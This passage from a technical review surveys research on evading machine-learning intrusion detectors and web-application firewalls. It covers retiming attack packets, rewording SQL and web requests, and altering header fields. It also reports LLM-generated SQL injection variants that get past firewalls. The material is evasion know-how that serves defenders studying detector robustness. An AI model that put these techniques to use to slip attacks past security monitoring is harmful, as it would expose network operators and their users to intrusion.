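### TANTRA: changing nothing but the timing

*TANTRA* (Sharon, Liu and colleagues, 2021) removed the uncertainty about injected packets by changing only the send times. The researchers trained a neural network on benign traffic from the target network to predict the gap before the next packet from the sizes and times of earlier packets. They then sent each attack packet after the predicted gap. The attacker needs a recording of benign traffic from the target network but no knowledge of the detector.

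They tested eight attacks against three detectors that used Kitsune's features and were trained only on benign traffic. The table shows the detection rate before and after the timing change.

| Attack | Single autoencoder | Kitsune's autoencoders | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active wiretap | 98.0% → 0% | 99.0% → 0% | 68.7% → 7.3% |
| Man-in-the-middle | 23.8% → 0% | 78.2% → 1.4% | 1.5% → 0% |
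| Fuzzing | 67.5% → 1.0% | 92.4% → 0% | 49.3% → 0.8% |
| Mirai botnet | 88.9% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 0.8% → 0.4% |
| SSDP flood | 71.9% → 10.2% | 100% → 0% | 99.9% → 0% |
| SSL renegotiation | 89.3% → 1.2% | 39.2% → 0% | 6.8% → 0% |
| Password guessing | 25.5% → 0% | 22.8% → 0% | 87.9% → 9.3% |
| SQL injection | 23.8% → 0% | 33.3% → 0% | 100% → 17.9% |

(An isolation forest scores a record by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest.)

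Sharon and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.99% after tuning the attack. That figure appears to be the share of attack traffic that went undetected, which makes it a poor measure of the timing change's effect. The isolation forest, for example, missed more than 99% of the Mirai traffic before its timing was changed. The strongest evidence comes from cases where detection was high to begin with, such as Kitsune, whose detection rate fell from 99% or more to zero on the wiretap, Mirai and SSDP flood attacks.

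For Mirai and Kitsune, timing alone therefore did as well as Han and colleagues' combination of timing and extra packets. The comparison is not quite fair, because TANTRA puts no limit on the delay. Sharon and colleagues judged the attacks by detection rate, so their results don't show how much force the SSDP flood had left. Slowing a flood to the pace of normal traffic may hide it from the detector by removing most of its force.

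Most of these tests also changed recorded traffic. Sharon and colleagues ran one attack, the man-in-the-middle, on a live network, where a proxy released each packet at the chosen time while the target's replies came in. Kitsune's anomaly score rose slightly but stayed below the alert threshold. This suggests that the method can work with real network delays, at least for an attacker who already sits between two machines and controls when packets are forwarded. Other models trained on retimed attacks caught 46% of attacks of a type they had not seen, with a false-positive rate of 21%.

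### What tests in 2026 have changed

The learned timing model may not have been necessary. *Evaluating Traffic Reshaping Attacks Against Machine-Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bushur, 2026), a master's thesis at Purdue University, compared a TANTRA-like attack with a much simpler one that puts a fixed gap between packets. The simple version often reduced Kitsune's detection about as much. A fixed gap is more regular than almost any benign traffic, so Kitsune was probably detecting the original attacks by their pace, not their regularity. If so, attackers need much less preparation, because they don't have to record benign traffic and train a model on it. Supervised models trained on both original and retimed attacks were the most robust.

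More finely calculated timing changes have been less effective. *PANDA*, by Swain and colleagues, turns a series of packets into an image so that an attacker can use methods developed to fool image classifiers. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, rebuilt this attack, which changes only the 32 bits that encode each packet's inter-arrival time. The changes fooled the autoencoder while the packets stayed in memory, but when the packets were saved as a capture and read back, the anomaly scores returned almost to their original values. A capture needs timestamps that are in whole microseconds and move forward, and meeting those requirements undid much of the calculated change. The method can also set a bit to 0.5, a value no real timestamp can contain.

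This doesn't undermine TANTRA, whose delays don't depend on the value of single bits, but it means that a timing test should save or send the changed packets before recomputing the features. Bunzel and Siwakoti also built two detectors of manipulated timing. The one that worked on saved captures flagged 98.6% of the altered windows and one of 1,342 unaltered ones. Both detectors check for errors in the timing bits that the attack changes, and the attacker in these tests doesn't know about the detectors. An attacker who did could also aim for timing that looks normal to the extra detector.

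*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) studies detectors that divide time into fixed two-second windows. For each flow and window, the extractor computes five features: the number of packets, the number of bytes, the time covered, and the mean and spread of the gaps between packets. A small delay moves a packet that arrives just before a boundary into the next window. The attacker in the study shifts packets across these boundaries by at most one second or the spread of the flow's own gaps, whichever is smaller. The extractor then recomputes all five features from the shifted packets.

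The effect varied widely across 14 attack categories. In ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, the evasion rate stayed below 1.5% for floods, scanning and password guessing against all three models. For ransomware traffic, it was about 6% against the two tree-based models and 41% against the neural network, which had been less accurate from the start. In the newer CIC IIoT 2025 dataset, the two denial-of-service categories, both slow attacks that hold connections open, had evasion rates of 79% to 96%.

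Part of that success comes from how Ennaji and colleagues count evasions. When the attacker moves the only packets in a window, the window produces no record, and their headline rate includes this as an evasion even though the packets turn up in the next window. Sparse traffic makes such empty windows more likely. A control channel with gaps of exactly ten seconds has a spread of zero, so the limit on delay prevents this attacker from shifting its packets at all, although real malware could easily vary its timer. The low rates therefore apply to small shifts around window boundaries and not to slowing an attack down.

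*NOS-Gate* (Bilal, Tariq and Ahmed, 2026) presents a detector for home gateways that uses timing, packet sizes and signs of congestion. In the test, the simulated attacker has to send a minimum number of bytes, so it cannot evade detection by hardly attacking. The test also limits how much the attack may delay other traffic and how far the gaps in its traffic may differ from those of a comparable benign device.

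Bilal and colleagues measure that distance as the average amount by which the gaps would have to change for the two distributions to match. If a benign device had gaps of 7, 9, 12 and 16 seconds, the regular ten-second control channel would be $(3+1+2+6)/4=3$ seconds away. The irregular one from the earlier example would be zero seconds away, because it has the same four gaps in a different order. In the actual test, the distance applies only within windows of 250 milliseconds that contain at least two packets, so it puts no limit on very sparse traffic, which the detector has to recognise by its packet counts and sizes.

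At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, NOS-Gate detected 95.2% of the malicious episodes, and the best of the other methods detected 85.7%. All the traffic was synthetic, so these rates may not hold in a real home. Still, they show that timing-controlled attacks do not always evade detection as completely as they did in TANTRA, especially when the attacker has to keep sending a useful amount of data and the detector measures more than the gaps between the attacker's packets. A flood that fills a shared connection delays other people's packets, and spacing the flood more naturally does not hide that delay, so the attacker has to send less.

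## Request structure and protocol header fields

Padding and delay change the size and timing of an attack but not the wording of its requests. When a detector inspects web requests, an attacker can also reword them so that the server responds as before but the model computes different features. The attacker can also change many header fields, because the attacker's own machine sets them.

### Many requests with one meaning

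Suppose a customer of an online bookshop wants the second page of its gardening books. Any of these addresses brings up that page:

1. `shop.example/search?topic=gardening&page=2`
2. `SHOP.example/search?page=2&topic=gardening`
3. `shop.example/search?topic=gardening&page=2&ref=newsletter`

Host names are case-insensitive, the shop's software looks up parameters by name regardless of order, and `ref` only records how the customer found the shop, but these differences still change the features.

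| Feature | Address 1 | Address 2 | Address 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 42 | 42 | 57 |
| Capital letters | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Parameters | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| First parameter | topic | page | topic |
| Share of digits | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The rest of the request can vary too. Browsers send optional headers, such as a list of preferred languages, which a shop with only one language ignores. The format of a submitted form can also change. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested the password-reset pages of about 50 popular websites by converting the form requests from the most common format to another. More than 90% of the sites accepted both formats.

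Rewording takes an attacker a few bytes and almost no time. Database queries allow far more variation than a search address, because SQL has many ways to express the same condition. The same is true of cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a victim's browser run the attacker's code. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection* (2026) warns that a detector relying on exact strings or shallow patterns may miss a reworded attack that does the same thing in the browser.

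An attacker can reword a request but still needs it to have the same effect. A query that copies a customer table, for example, has to make the database read that table. But a monitor that sees only the request has to infer the effect from the text.

### What models compute from a request

The simplest features are the length of the URL or the whole request and the counts of letters, digits and punctuation marks. Length, like the forward byte total, is easier to raise than to lower, and an attacker can raise it by adding one unused parameter. Adding harmless text can raise or lower the proportion of each character type because it dilutes the original text.

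Token features are closer to the meaning of the text. A token is a unit of the language, such as a keyword, a number or a comparison sign. If the tokenizer first converts the text to lower case, capital letters don't affect the features. Extra tokens still change the token counts. Some models also use the order of the tokens or which ones appear near each other.

Header order reflects the client software rather than the content of the request. A given browser version tends to send its headers in the same order, and a simple script often uses a different one. Servers generally ignore the order of headers with different names, so an attacker can copy a browser's order and still get a normal response. The feature therefore detects only tools that don't copy this order.

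*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested a small neural network on 10,000 web addresses, half of them used for phishing. The network classified 85.7% of them correctly, but its accuracy averaged 61% over a range of edits to the feature values of up to 0.3 standard deviations. A coded rating of the address's length was among the features whose contribution to the network's decisions changed most.

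That makes length a feature to watch, but the edited records don't correspond to real addresses. Rajhans and Khawarev say the features take two or three possible values. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the largest edit moves it by at most 0.15, to a value that no address can produce.

### Learned web-application firewalls

A web-application firewall sits in front of a web server and blocks requests that look like attacks. Most use hand-written rules, and some add a trained model. In *WAF-A-MoLE*, Demetrio and Costa (2020) compared models that represent SQL queries in three ways. A neural network uses sequences of characters, and four other models use token counts. The third kind, SQLiGoT, turns the query into a graph that links nearby tokens and classifies it with a support vector machine.

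The table shows how the detectors performed on 8,000 attack queries and 8,000 benign ones before any rewording. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Features | Model | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of characters | Neural network | 96.7% | 0.2% |
| Token counts | Naive Bayes | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Token counts | Random forest and two support vector machines | 97.8–98.8% | unclear |
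| Token graph with direction | Support vector machine | 97.1–97.3% | 16% |
| Token graph without direction | Support vector machine | 97.1–97.3% | 4.5% |

Naive Bayes, which treats every token count as independent evidence, flagged nearly everything. The published figures for the other token-count models are inconsistent because they show no false alarms but an accuracy about equal to the detection rate, which is impossible when half the test set is benign.

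The attack program started from one query that every model had classified with full confidence as an attack. It generated equivalent queries, kept those with lower attack scores, and reworded them again. This search got past all the models. For comparison, Demetrio and Costa ran 100 searches that reworded the query at random. The graph models withstood these, but the character model's confidence fell quickly and the token-count models did badly too.

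Demetrio and Costa attribute the difference mainly to the features. Counting tokens discards so much structure that 20,000 benign training queries produced only 768 distinct rows, and benign and attack queries overlapped. The graph records each token's neighbours, so the same information appears in several features and a random change is less likely to alter the result. The hardest model to evade used a graph that ignored both the direction and the distance between nearby tokens. However, these results are for a single starting query and show how the scores fell rather than an evasion rate.

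*ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023), a successor to that work, reports the missing rates. Its features are 62 hand-written rules against SQL injection, each equal to 1 if the rule matches the request and 0 otherwise. The rules come from the Core Rule Set, a public collection that many firewalls build on. Experts normally set each rule's weight by hand, but this paper's model learned the weights. The WAF-A-MoLE program then reworded every attack, using up to 2,000 queries to the model for each one.

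The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, before and after the attacks were reworded. The first dataset contains generated SQL queries, and the second has benign requests from real traffic. "Retrained" models were also trained on 5,000 reworded attacks.

| Model, all 62 rules | Generated queries | Generated, retrained | Real benign traffic | Real benign traffic, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
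| Weights set by hand | 61.0% → 39.1% | – | 75.7% → 30.9% | – |
| Linear support vector machine | 86.8% → 64.0% | 85.3% → 82.6% | 99.4% → 69.9% | 99.3% → 93.5% |
| Random forest | 87.0% → 64.3% | 87.2% → 84.9% | 99.6% → 87.5% | 99.7% → 95.1% |
| Linear machine with capped weights | 82.6% → 58.7% | 84.2% → 81.8% | 99.5% → 98.3% | 99.7% → 98.4% |

Learning the weights helped, but the models without retraining still lost about 23 percentage points on the generated queries. On the second dataset, capping the weights so that no rule could dominate kept detection above 98%. The cap was not enough on the first dataset, where adding rules lowered detection. The capped model detected 76.7% of the reworded attacks with a smaller set of rules, but 58.7% with all 62. Floris and colleagues suggest that the added rules gave the attack more patterns to remove.

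Retraining worked well in every case, partly because rewording a query can accidentally trigger rules that the original did not, and the retrained models gave those rules more weight. Since the same program produced the training and test attacks, these figures may overstate how well the models would handle a different style of rewording.

In both studies, the attacker sees the model's score after each attempt. A real firewall shows only whether it blocked the request, which makes the search harder because most small changes don't alter that result.

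Language models can now write variants without such a search. In *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026), four generators built on language models got an average of 21% to 23% of their requests past ten firewalls, compared with 13% for GPT-4o without the added components. One version that started from sample requests reached 36%. Only two of the ten firewalls were learned models, so the averages are weak evidence about how well learned models resist these requests. A request that gets past a firewall also may not work. About 64% of one generator's requests ran on the test database, compared with only 28% of another's.

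Some robustness figures for newer models measure resistance to small numerical changes rather than to reworded requests. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) reports 99.77% adversarial robustness for a combination of models that process requests through a language model. Its training uses the fast gradient sign method, which makes small changes to the numbers a model receives. Rewording a request can change those numbers by much more, and in directions not covered in training.

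### Handshake fingerprints

Encryption hides the request from a network monitor, but the client must first send an opening message, usually unencrypted, that lists the protocol versions, encryption methods and optional extensions it supports. A detector can condense these lists into a fingerprint. JA3, a widely used format, is a short code computed from five fields in the message. Two browsers often have different fingerprints, and malware that includes its own encryption library may have one that no benign program on the network shares.

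The client's software sets these fields. An attacker can't change them after the message is sent, but can choose different software beforehand. Malware that uses the operating system's encryption library will often have the same fingerprint as benign programs that use it. Copying a browser's lists of supported methods into other software is harder, because the server may pick any listed method and the client must then support it.

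Changing one entry also produces a completely different fingerprint code, so a model that treats the code as a category can't distinguish a minor software update from an unknown program. Chrome now shuffles the order of its TLS extensions for each connection, which gives a single browser many JA3 codes. The newer JA4 format sorts the lists first, so their order doesn't affect the code.

### Domain names

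Domain names are also often visible in the lookup that precedes the connection and in the client's opening message, although newer protocols can encrypt both. Detectors use features such as a name's length, its share of digits and how often its letter pairs occur in ordinary words. These features help find malware that generates names by formula. For instance, `q7xk2vz9.example` has three digits and no vowels before the dot, while `gardenbooks.example` has no digits and four vowels.

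An attacker who registers the second kind of name looks normal on all these features. The attacker must pay a registration fee and set up the name before the malware uses it. The domain's age is harder to change, because the attacker must wait or buy an old name. The number of machines on the network that regularly visit the domain is harder still to change.

### Who controls the header fields

The same distinction between choosing a value in advance and changing it later applies to packet headers.

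| Field | Who sets it | What breaks if it changes | Can the attacker choose it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live (how many more routers a packet may cross) | The sender's operating system; each router then subtracts one | Packets don't arrive if it is too low | Yes, for packets the attacker sends |
| TCP flags | Each side's TCP software, following the state of the connection | Wrong opening or closing flags break the connection | Partly, for example in how the client closes the connection |
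| Initial window size (how much data a side will accept before confirming receipt) | Each side's operating system | A very small window slows the other side's data | Yes, for the attacker's side |
| Source port | The client's operating system, usually from a temporary range | Usually nothing | Yes |
| Destination port | The operator of the service | The client reaches another service or none | Only when the attacker runs the server |
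| Source address | The client's network | Replies go elsewhere, so a TCP connection can't open | By sending from another machine |
| Destination address | The operator of the server | The client reaches the wrong machine | Only when the attacker runs the server |

Time-to-live depends on the sender's starting value and the number of routers a packet crosses, though it is easy to mistake for a property of the attack. Operating systems commonly start it at 64 or 128, and each router subtracts one. If two laptops with different starting values send the same request through 12 routers, the monitor records 52 for one and 116 for the other, so a model that associates 116 with attacks has learned a shortcut.

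Whether an attacker can change a header field also depends on the packet's direction. In Rajhans and Khawarev's test on UNSW-NB15, the time-to-live of packets from the server was one of the two features whose contribution changed most. An attacker cannot change this or other backward (server-to-client) features unless they run the server.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* leaves flags and window sizes unchanged because it assumes that attackers control what their machines send and when, but not how the protocol software packages the exchange. This assumption is reasonable for malware with few privileges on someone else's laptop. However, the study's robustness figures don't cover an attacker who owns the sending machine and can change its settings or install another operating system before connecting. The study removes ports and addresses before training, so its models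 can't rely on them.

Changing a single header field may make the traffic stand out more. Operating systems have characteristic combinations of time-to-live and window size, so a time-to-live typical of one system paired with a window size typical of another may be rare in benign traffic. A model that uses both fields can learn this. An attacker who switches to a different operating system avoids the mismatch because both fields change together.

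Flag counts also change as a side effect of other changes to the traffic. Nearly every TCP packet after the first carries the ACK flag, which confirms that earlier data arrived. An attacker who splits ten such packets into twenty therefore also doubles the forward ACK count, and a feature-space test of that split has to double it too.

### When the monitor and the server disagree

All these features depend on the assumption that the monitor and the server interpret traffic the same way. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that this assumption fails. Detectors at the time searched traffic for known strings. This required predicting what the receiving machine would do with each packet, but a packet often doesn't contain enough information for that.

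Suppose a client sends the word "GARDEN" one letter per packet, with an extra packet containing "X". If the monitor accepts the extra packet and the server rejects it, the monitor reads "GARXDEN" and the server reads "GARDEN". Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion, and a lenient monitor is more prone to it. They use "evasion" only for the opposite case, in which the server accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, as a strict monitor is more likely to do. The word is now used more broadly.

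Some disagreements came from plain errors, such as a monitor failing to verify a packet's checksum. Others couldn't be fixed without outside information. For example, a packet's time-to-live may be enough to reach the monitor but not the server behind it, which can't be determined without knowing the network's layout. Operating systems also differed in which data they kept when two pieces of a packet overlapped. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular detectors and found them all vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

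A learned detector that uses flow features can have the same problem, because its extractor counts packets whether or not the server accepts them. In the login example from the first section, the laptop sent six packets totalling 900 bytes. If the extractor also counts two 300-byte packets that the server never processed, the flow has eight forward packets, 1,500 bytes and a mean size of 187.5 bytes instead of 150. The receiving program usually limits padding because it must tolerate the extra bytes, but that limit doesn't apply to packets the server never processes.

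Akhavani and colleagues found the modern version of this disagreement in web requests. They left the attack unchanged and altered only the structure around it, such as the markers that separate the parts of a form. From 373,670 test requests, they found 1,207 distinct cases in which a firewall let the attack through and the web software behind the firewall still read it correctly. They found no such case for one of the five firewalls.

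The researchers counted an altered request as a success only if the web software parsed the attack. Without that check, they could have wrongly counted more than half of the altered requests as successes, because firewalls often let through malformed requests that no server would understand. The firewalls relied mainly on rules, but a machine-learning model placed after the same faulty parser would receive the same wrong input.

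### Canonicalisation

The matching remedy is to parse the request as the server would, reduce it to one standard form and compute the features only then. This is called canonicalisation. Write $r\sim r'$ if the server treats two requests alike, and let $c$ be the function that produces the standard form. Ideally,

$$c(r)=c(r') \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r\sim r'.$$

The model then receives $\varphi(c(r))$, which is identical for all equivalent requests, so rewording can't change its output. If $c$ gives two equivalent requests different forms, the attacker can still try to evade the model by switching between them. If it gives the same form to requests that do different things, the model loses information, much as the token-count models did.

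*Towards automated web application logic reconstruction for application level security* (2015) divides parsing into three stages, which fit the bookshop. The first follows the HTTP standard and separates the host name, path and parameters, so the monitor can put the host name in lower case. The second follows the web framework, the software library on which the shop runs, and turns the parameters into names and values. The third follows the application, which reads `page` and `topic` and ignores `ref` when it chooses the books. After dropping `ref` and sorting the rest by name, the monitor has the same result for all three addresses:

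`shop.example/search?page=2&topic=gardening`

In every case, the length is now 42 characters, and there are two parameters and no capital letters. The third stage requires knowledge of this shop, because on another site `ref` might select a discount, and dropping it would merge requests with different effects.

Akhavani and colleagues built a canonicaliser for multipart forms, the format used for file uploads. Its strict parser keeps only the necessary pieces of a request and writes a new request from them. In their example, a harmless request to upload a text file contains erratic capitals and tabs, which the canonicaliser replaces with standard capitals and spacing. They tested it on 63 requests that had previously passed a firewall. It rejected 55 as malformed or outdated and rewrote the other eight, which the firewall then blocked. It accepted the valid messages from three software test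 suites, but a busy website may have older clients that send unusual requests a strict parser would reject.

It takes less work to standardise only the most important part of a request, the values the user entered. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System for Classifying Web Injection* (2026) extracts these values, discards the parameter names, and replaces known patterns with standard tokens, so the same input looks the same on two different websites. The dictionary contains only patterns its designers thought of, so the same input written in an unfamiliar way may not be converted to the standard form.

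*Improving Network Intrusion Detection Classifiers by Non-payload-Based Exploit-Independent Obfuscations* (2018) notes that a perfect canonicaliser would make packet-level disguises, such as altered packet structure, useless. It proposes approximating one by training on disguised attacks. The approximation is rough. Even when feature selection also took the disguises into account, the chosen features differed from those of the nearest undisguised attack in 66% of cases on average, compared with 73% otherwise.

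Canonicalisation fails when the monitor and the server parse a request differently. If an address contains both `page=2` and `page=3`, some frameworks use the first value, some use the last and others keep both. If the monitor uses the first and the server uses the last, the monitor will compute features for page 2 while the server returns page 3. The monitor can avoid this mismatch by using the server's own parser or by rejecting ambiguous requests.

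Canonicalisation can also remove evidence of an attack. Few ordinary customers write a host name in erratic capitals, and Floris and colleagues' retrained models benefited from the odd patterns that rewording left behind. A detector can keep that evidence by giving the model a separate feature that measures how much the canonicaliser changed. The attacker can lower this value only by writing more conventionally, which leaves less freedom to reword.

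A monitor without the keys can't parse an encrypted request, so canonicalisation has to happen where the traffic is decrypted, usually at a proxy in front of the web server or in the server itself. Elsewhere on the network, the unused `ref` parameter adds 15 bytes to an encrypted packet, and the monitor can't remove them before computing the packet's size.

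## Why relying on controllable features makes evasion cheap, and what tests show

Changing a feature helps an attacker only if the model relies on it. For example, padding packets has no effect on a detector that ignores packet size. How hard it is to evade a detector therefore depends on how hard each change is to make and how far it moves the model's score. For the simplest kind of model, a short calculation combines these two factors.

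### The cheapest way past a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results to a constant $b$, and raises an alert if the total is above zero:

$$s=b+\sum_i w_i x_i>0.$$

Suppose changing feature $i$ by one unit costs the attacker $c_i$, measured in time, extra traffic or anything else the attacker wants to save. Features that are hard to change have a large $c_i$. Changing each feature $i$ by $\delta_i$ then costs $\sum_i c_i|\delta_i|$ in total. Lowd and Meek used this cost function in *Adversarial Learning*, an early work on attackers who study a classifier to evade it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) also allows infinite costs for features that the attacker needs to keep at their original values.

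An attacker who changes only feature $i$ has to move it by $s/|w_i|$ to bring the score down to zero. The cheapest single-feature evasion therefore costs

$$C=s\cdot\min_i\frac{c_i}{|w_i|},$$

where the minimum covers only features that can move far enough.

Take an attack with a score of 1.2 and a model with three features.

| Feature | Weight | Cost per unit | Change needed | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
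| Timing | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 units | 1.5 |
| Size | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 units | 1.2 |
| Server's reply | 0.9 | infinite | 1.3 units | infinite |

The attacker changes size, the feature with the smallest weight, because it is so easy to change. The server's reply has the largest weight but doesn't make evasion any harder. Someone who assessed this detector by ranking its features by weight would look at size last.

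An attacker can evade the detector at the lowest cost by changing only the best feature, as long as that feature can move far enough. Changing feature $i$ lowers the score by $|w_i|/c_i$ per unit of cost, and the best feature is the one with the largest ratio. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) also states that, for costs of this kind, changing a single feature is always among the best options.

Limits on how far the attacker can move each feature change the result. If size can move by only one unit, that move costs 0.5 and leaves a score of 0.7. Removing the rest takes 0.875 units of timing, for a total cost of 1.375, which is still less than evading by timing alone. If neither feature can move by more than 0.9 units, the attacker can lower the score by at most $0.9\times(0.8+0.5)=1.17$. The lowest reachable score is then 0.03, so the alert remains however high a cost the attacker accepts.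 Here the evidence from the server's reply does protect the detector, because the attacker cannot outweigh it.

How hard a feature is to change also depends on the direction of the change. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) gives each feature one cost for raising it and another for lowering it. This suits the forward byte total, which is much easier to raise than to lower. The $c_i$ in the formula should be the cost of moving the feature in the direction that makes the traffic look benign.

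### Why ordinary training ignores the attacker's costs

Training picks the weights that give the smallest total error on labelled examples:

$$\min_{w,b}\sum_j \ell\big(y_j,\,s(x_j)\big),$$

where $y_j$ is the correct label of example $j$ and $\ell$ measures how wrong the score is. The costs $c_i$ appear nowhere in this expression. The attacks in the training data are also unmodified, so nothing in the data penalises a model for relying on features that an attacker could change.

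If the three features in the example always had equal values in the training data, each training flow would get the same score with any three weights that add up to 2.2, and the models would have identical accuracy.

| Weights for timing, size and reply | Score of the attack | Cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 1.9 | 1.2 | 6 |

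Evading the third model takes more than seven times as much effort as evading the second, but no test on unmodified traffic would reveal the difference. Many training methods also penalise the sum of the squared weights. Among models that give the same scores, this penalty favours equal weights, which here produce the model that is easiest to evade. Real features are never perfectly equal, but many flow features are so closely related that different weights can still give nearly the same scores.

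Neural networks and decision trees have no such simple formula. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, define the problem for any classifier $f$ as finding the closest input with a different label:

$$\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

The distance $d$ can represent the attacker's effort, with a different weight for each feature. Most tests of detectors instead limit the attacker's changes and count how many attacks get through. Some limit how many features the attacker can change, and others limit how far each feature can move. These two kinds of test have given very different impressions of how fragile detectors are.

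### Five random features

In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues (2022) limited the number of features. They tested whether network protocols make detectors harder to fool than image classifiers, where an attacker can alter any pixel independently. They trained small neural networks on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Their attacker has full knowledge of the model and changes features one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the model labels the record benign.

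To model the protocol rules, they introduced "primary features", whose values restrict what other features can be. The transport protocol is the main example, since a UDP flow cannot have TCP flags. A program learned the permitted combinations from the training data. The attack could use a feature in TCP records if at least one training record combined that feature with TCP. On NSL-KDD, this allowed 112 of the model's inputs with TCP but only 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP, which carries network status messages. If the attack changed a UDP record's service to file transfer over TCP, the program also switched the protocol to TCP and zeroed every input not allowed with TCP.

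Even with these rules, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. In one NSL-KDD run, it changed about four features per record. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that the protocol constraints added no apparent robustness.

The rules ensure that a record is plausible, but not that it still describes the same attack. One of the most common edits changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because most of the IRC records in NSL-KDD were benign. Someone guessing passwords on a file server cannot switch to IRC and still attack the file server. The models were also poor detectors. In the same run, the network labelled 2,532 of 6,416 attack records (39%) benign before any were edited.

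Sheatsley and colleagues then tested what happens when the attacker cannot change most features, for instance because changing them would ruin the attack. They picked sets of features at random from the 41 in NSL-KDD and let the attacker change only those. They tried 55,723 sets on each of the 317 attack records that the model had classified with the greatest confidence, or 17.7 million attempts in total. The success rate began to fall once the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and with five it was slightly under 50%.

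They take this as evidence that the model's fragility isn't confined to a few features, so using fewer features may not help. But the average success rate doesn't establish this. Suppose five of the 41 features were decisive, each able to fool the model alone, and the other 36 were useless to the attacker. A random set of five would contain at least one decisive feature 49.7% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. A defender could then stop the attack by removing the five decisive features. Real features also work in combination, so this isn't a full explanation, but a defender would learn more from the success rates of individual sets than from the average.

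elShehaby and Matrawy reply that their defence chooses features by how hard they are to change rather than reducing their number. They expect an attacker to be left with fewer than five changeable features, and those would not be a random five. They also object that Sheatsley and colleagues edited feature values, while real traffic imposes many more constraints than the protocol rules, including side effects. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge the gap themselves and call it intractable to construct traffic by hand that matches an edited record. They suggest that an attacker could use a commercial traffic generator like the one that produced UNSW-NB15, but they didn't test this.

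elShehaby and Matrawy sort tests into four levels of realism. At the first, the tester edits features without regard to any constraints. At the second, the edits respect relationships between features. At the third, the tester changes real traffic and keeps the connection working, but the attack may no longer achieve anything, as when long delays are added to a flood. Only at the fourth does the attack still work. The five-feature test is at the second level. It shows that a model can depend heavily on a few inputs, but not that an attacker could change those inputs in practice.

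### Forty-two features with a limit on each

In the preprint *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro let the attacker change many more features, 42 of the 82 in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, but limited how far each could move. Zaro trained four detectors: a random forest; XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones; a convolutional network; and a transformer, a neural network that learns how much each feature should influence the others. Zaro set each detector's alert threshold to allow a false-positive rate of 1% on a separate set of benign flows, and ran everything with five random seeds, which changed the data split and the models' starting points.

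The limits apply on a logarithmic scale, so they roughly cap the factor by which a feature can change. Under the smaller limit, the median controllable feature could rise or fall by a factor of about 1.9, so a mean packet size of 100 bytes could become anything from about 52 to 191 bytes. Under the larger limit, the median factor was 5, and a quarter of the features had factors above 13. Zaro considers the smaller limit plausible for an attacker who controls sending speed and packet size, and treats the larger one as a stress test.

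The table shows the lowest detection rate under any of the step-by-step attacks. Since the models detected almost every original attack, the evasion rate is close to 100% minus these figures.

| Typical limit on each feature | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| About 1.9 times | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
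| About 5 times | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

How far the convolutional network's detection rate fell depended on how the attacker chose the changes. Random changes up to the larger limit left the rate at 96.7%, and changes designed using a substitute model left it at 75.8%. It fell to around 20% only when the attacker could inspect the convolutional network's internals or read its score after every attempt, and intruders rarely have either kind of access.

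Full knowledge of the model did not always produce the strongest attack. In Zaro's test with the smaller limit, the convolutional network detected 97.0% of attacks when the attacker had full access and followed the model's gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes. It detected 90.9% under the attack that only read its scores. That attack ran on a smaller sample in which rare attack types counted for more, which may explain part of the difference. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) argues that a model that withstands an attacker with full access must also withstand weaker attackers. This holds if the test finds the best possible attack, but following gradients doesn't guarantee that.

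### Proving that no permitted change works

Ordinary searches can also fail against decision trees, because a search that changes one feature at a time may miss an evasion that requires changing two together. Zaro therefore used the method of Kantchelian and colleagues to solve the problem exactly for both tree models.

This is possible because a tree only compares features with fixed thresholds. If one tree checks whether the mean packet size is above 80 bytes and another checks whether it is above 120, only three ranges matter (up to 80, above 80 and up to 120, and above 120), because all values within a range give the same results. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, represents each comparison as 0 or 1 and rules out contradictions, such as a size above 120 but not above 80. A solver then searches for a combination within the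 limits that brings the model's score below the alert threshold. If it proves that none exists, no permitted edit to that flow can evade the model.

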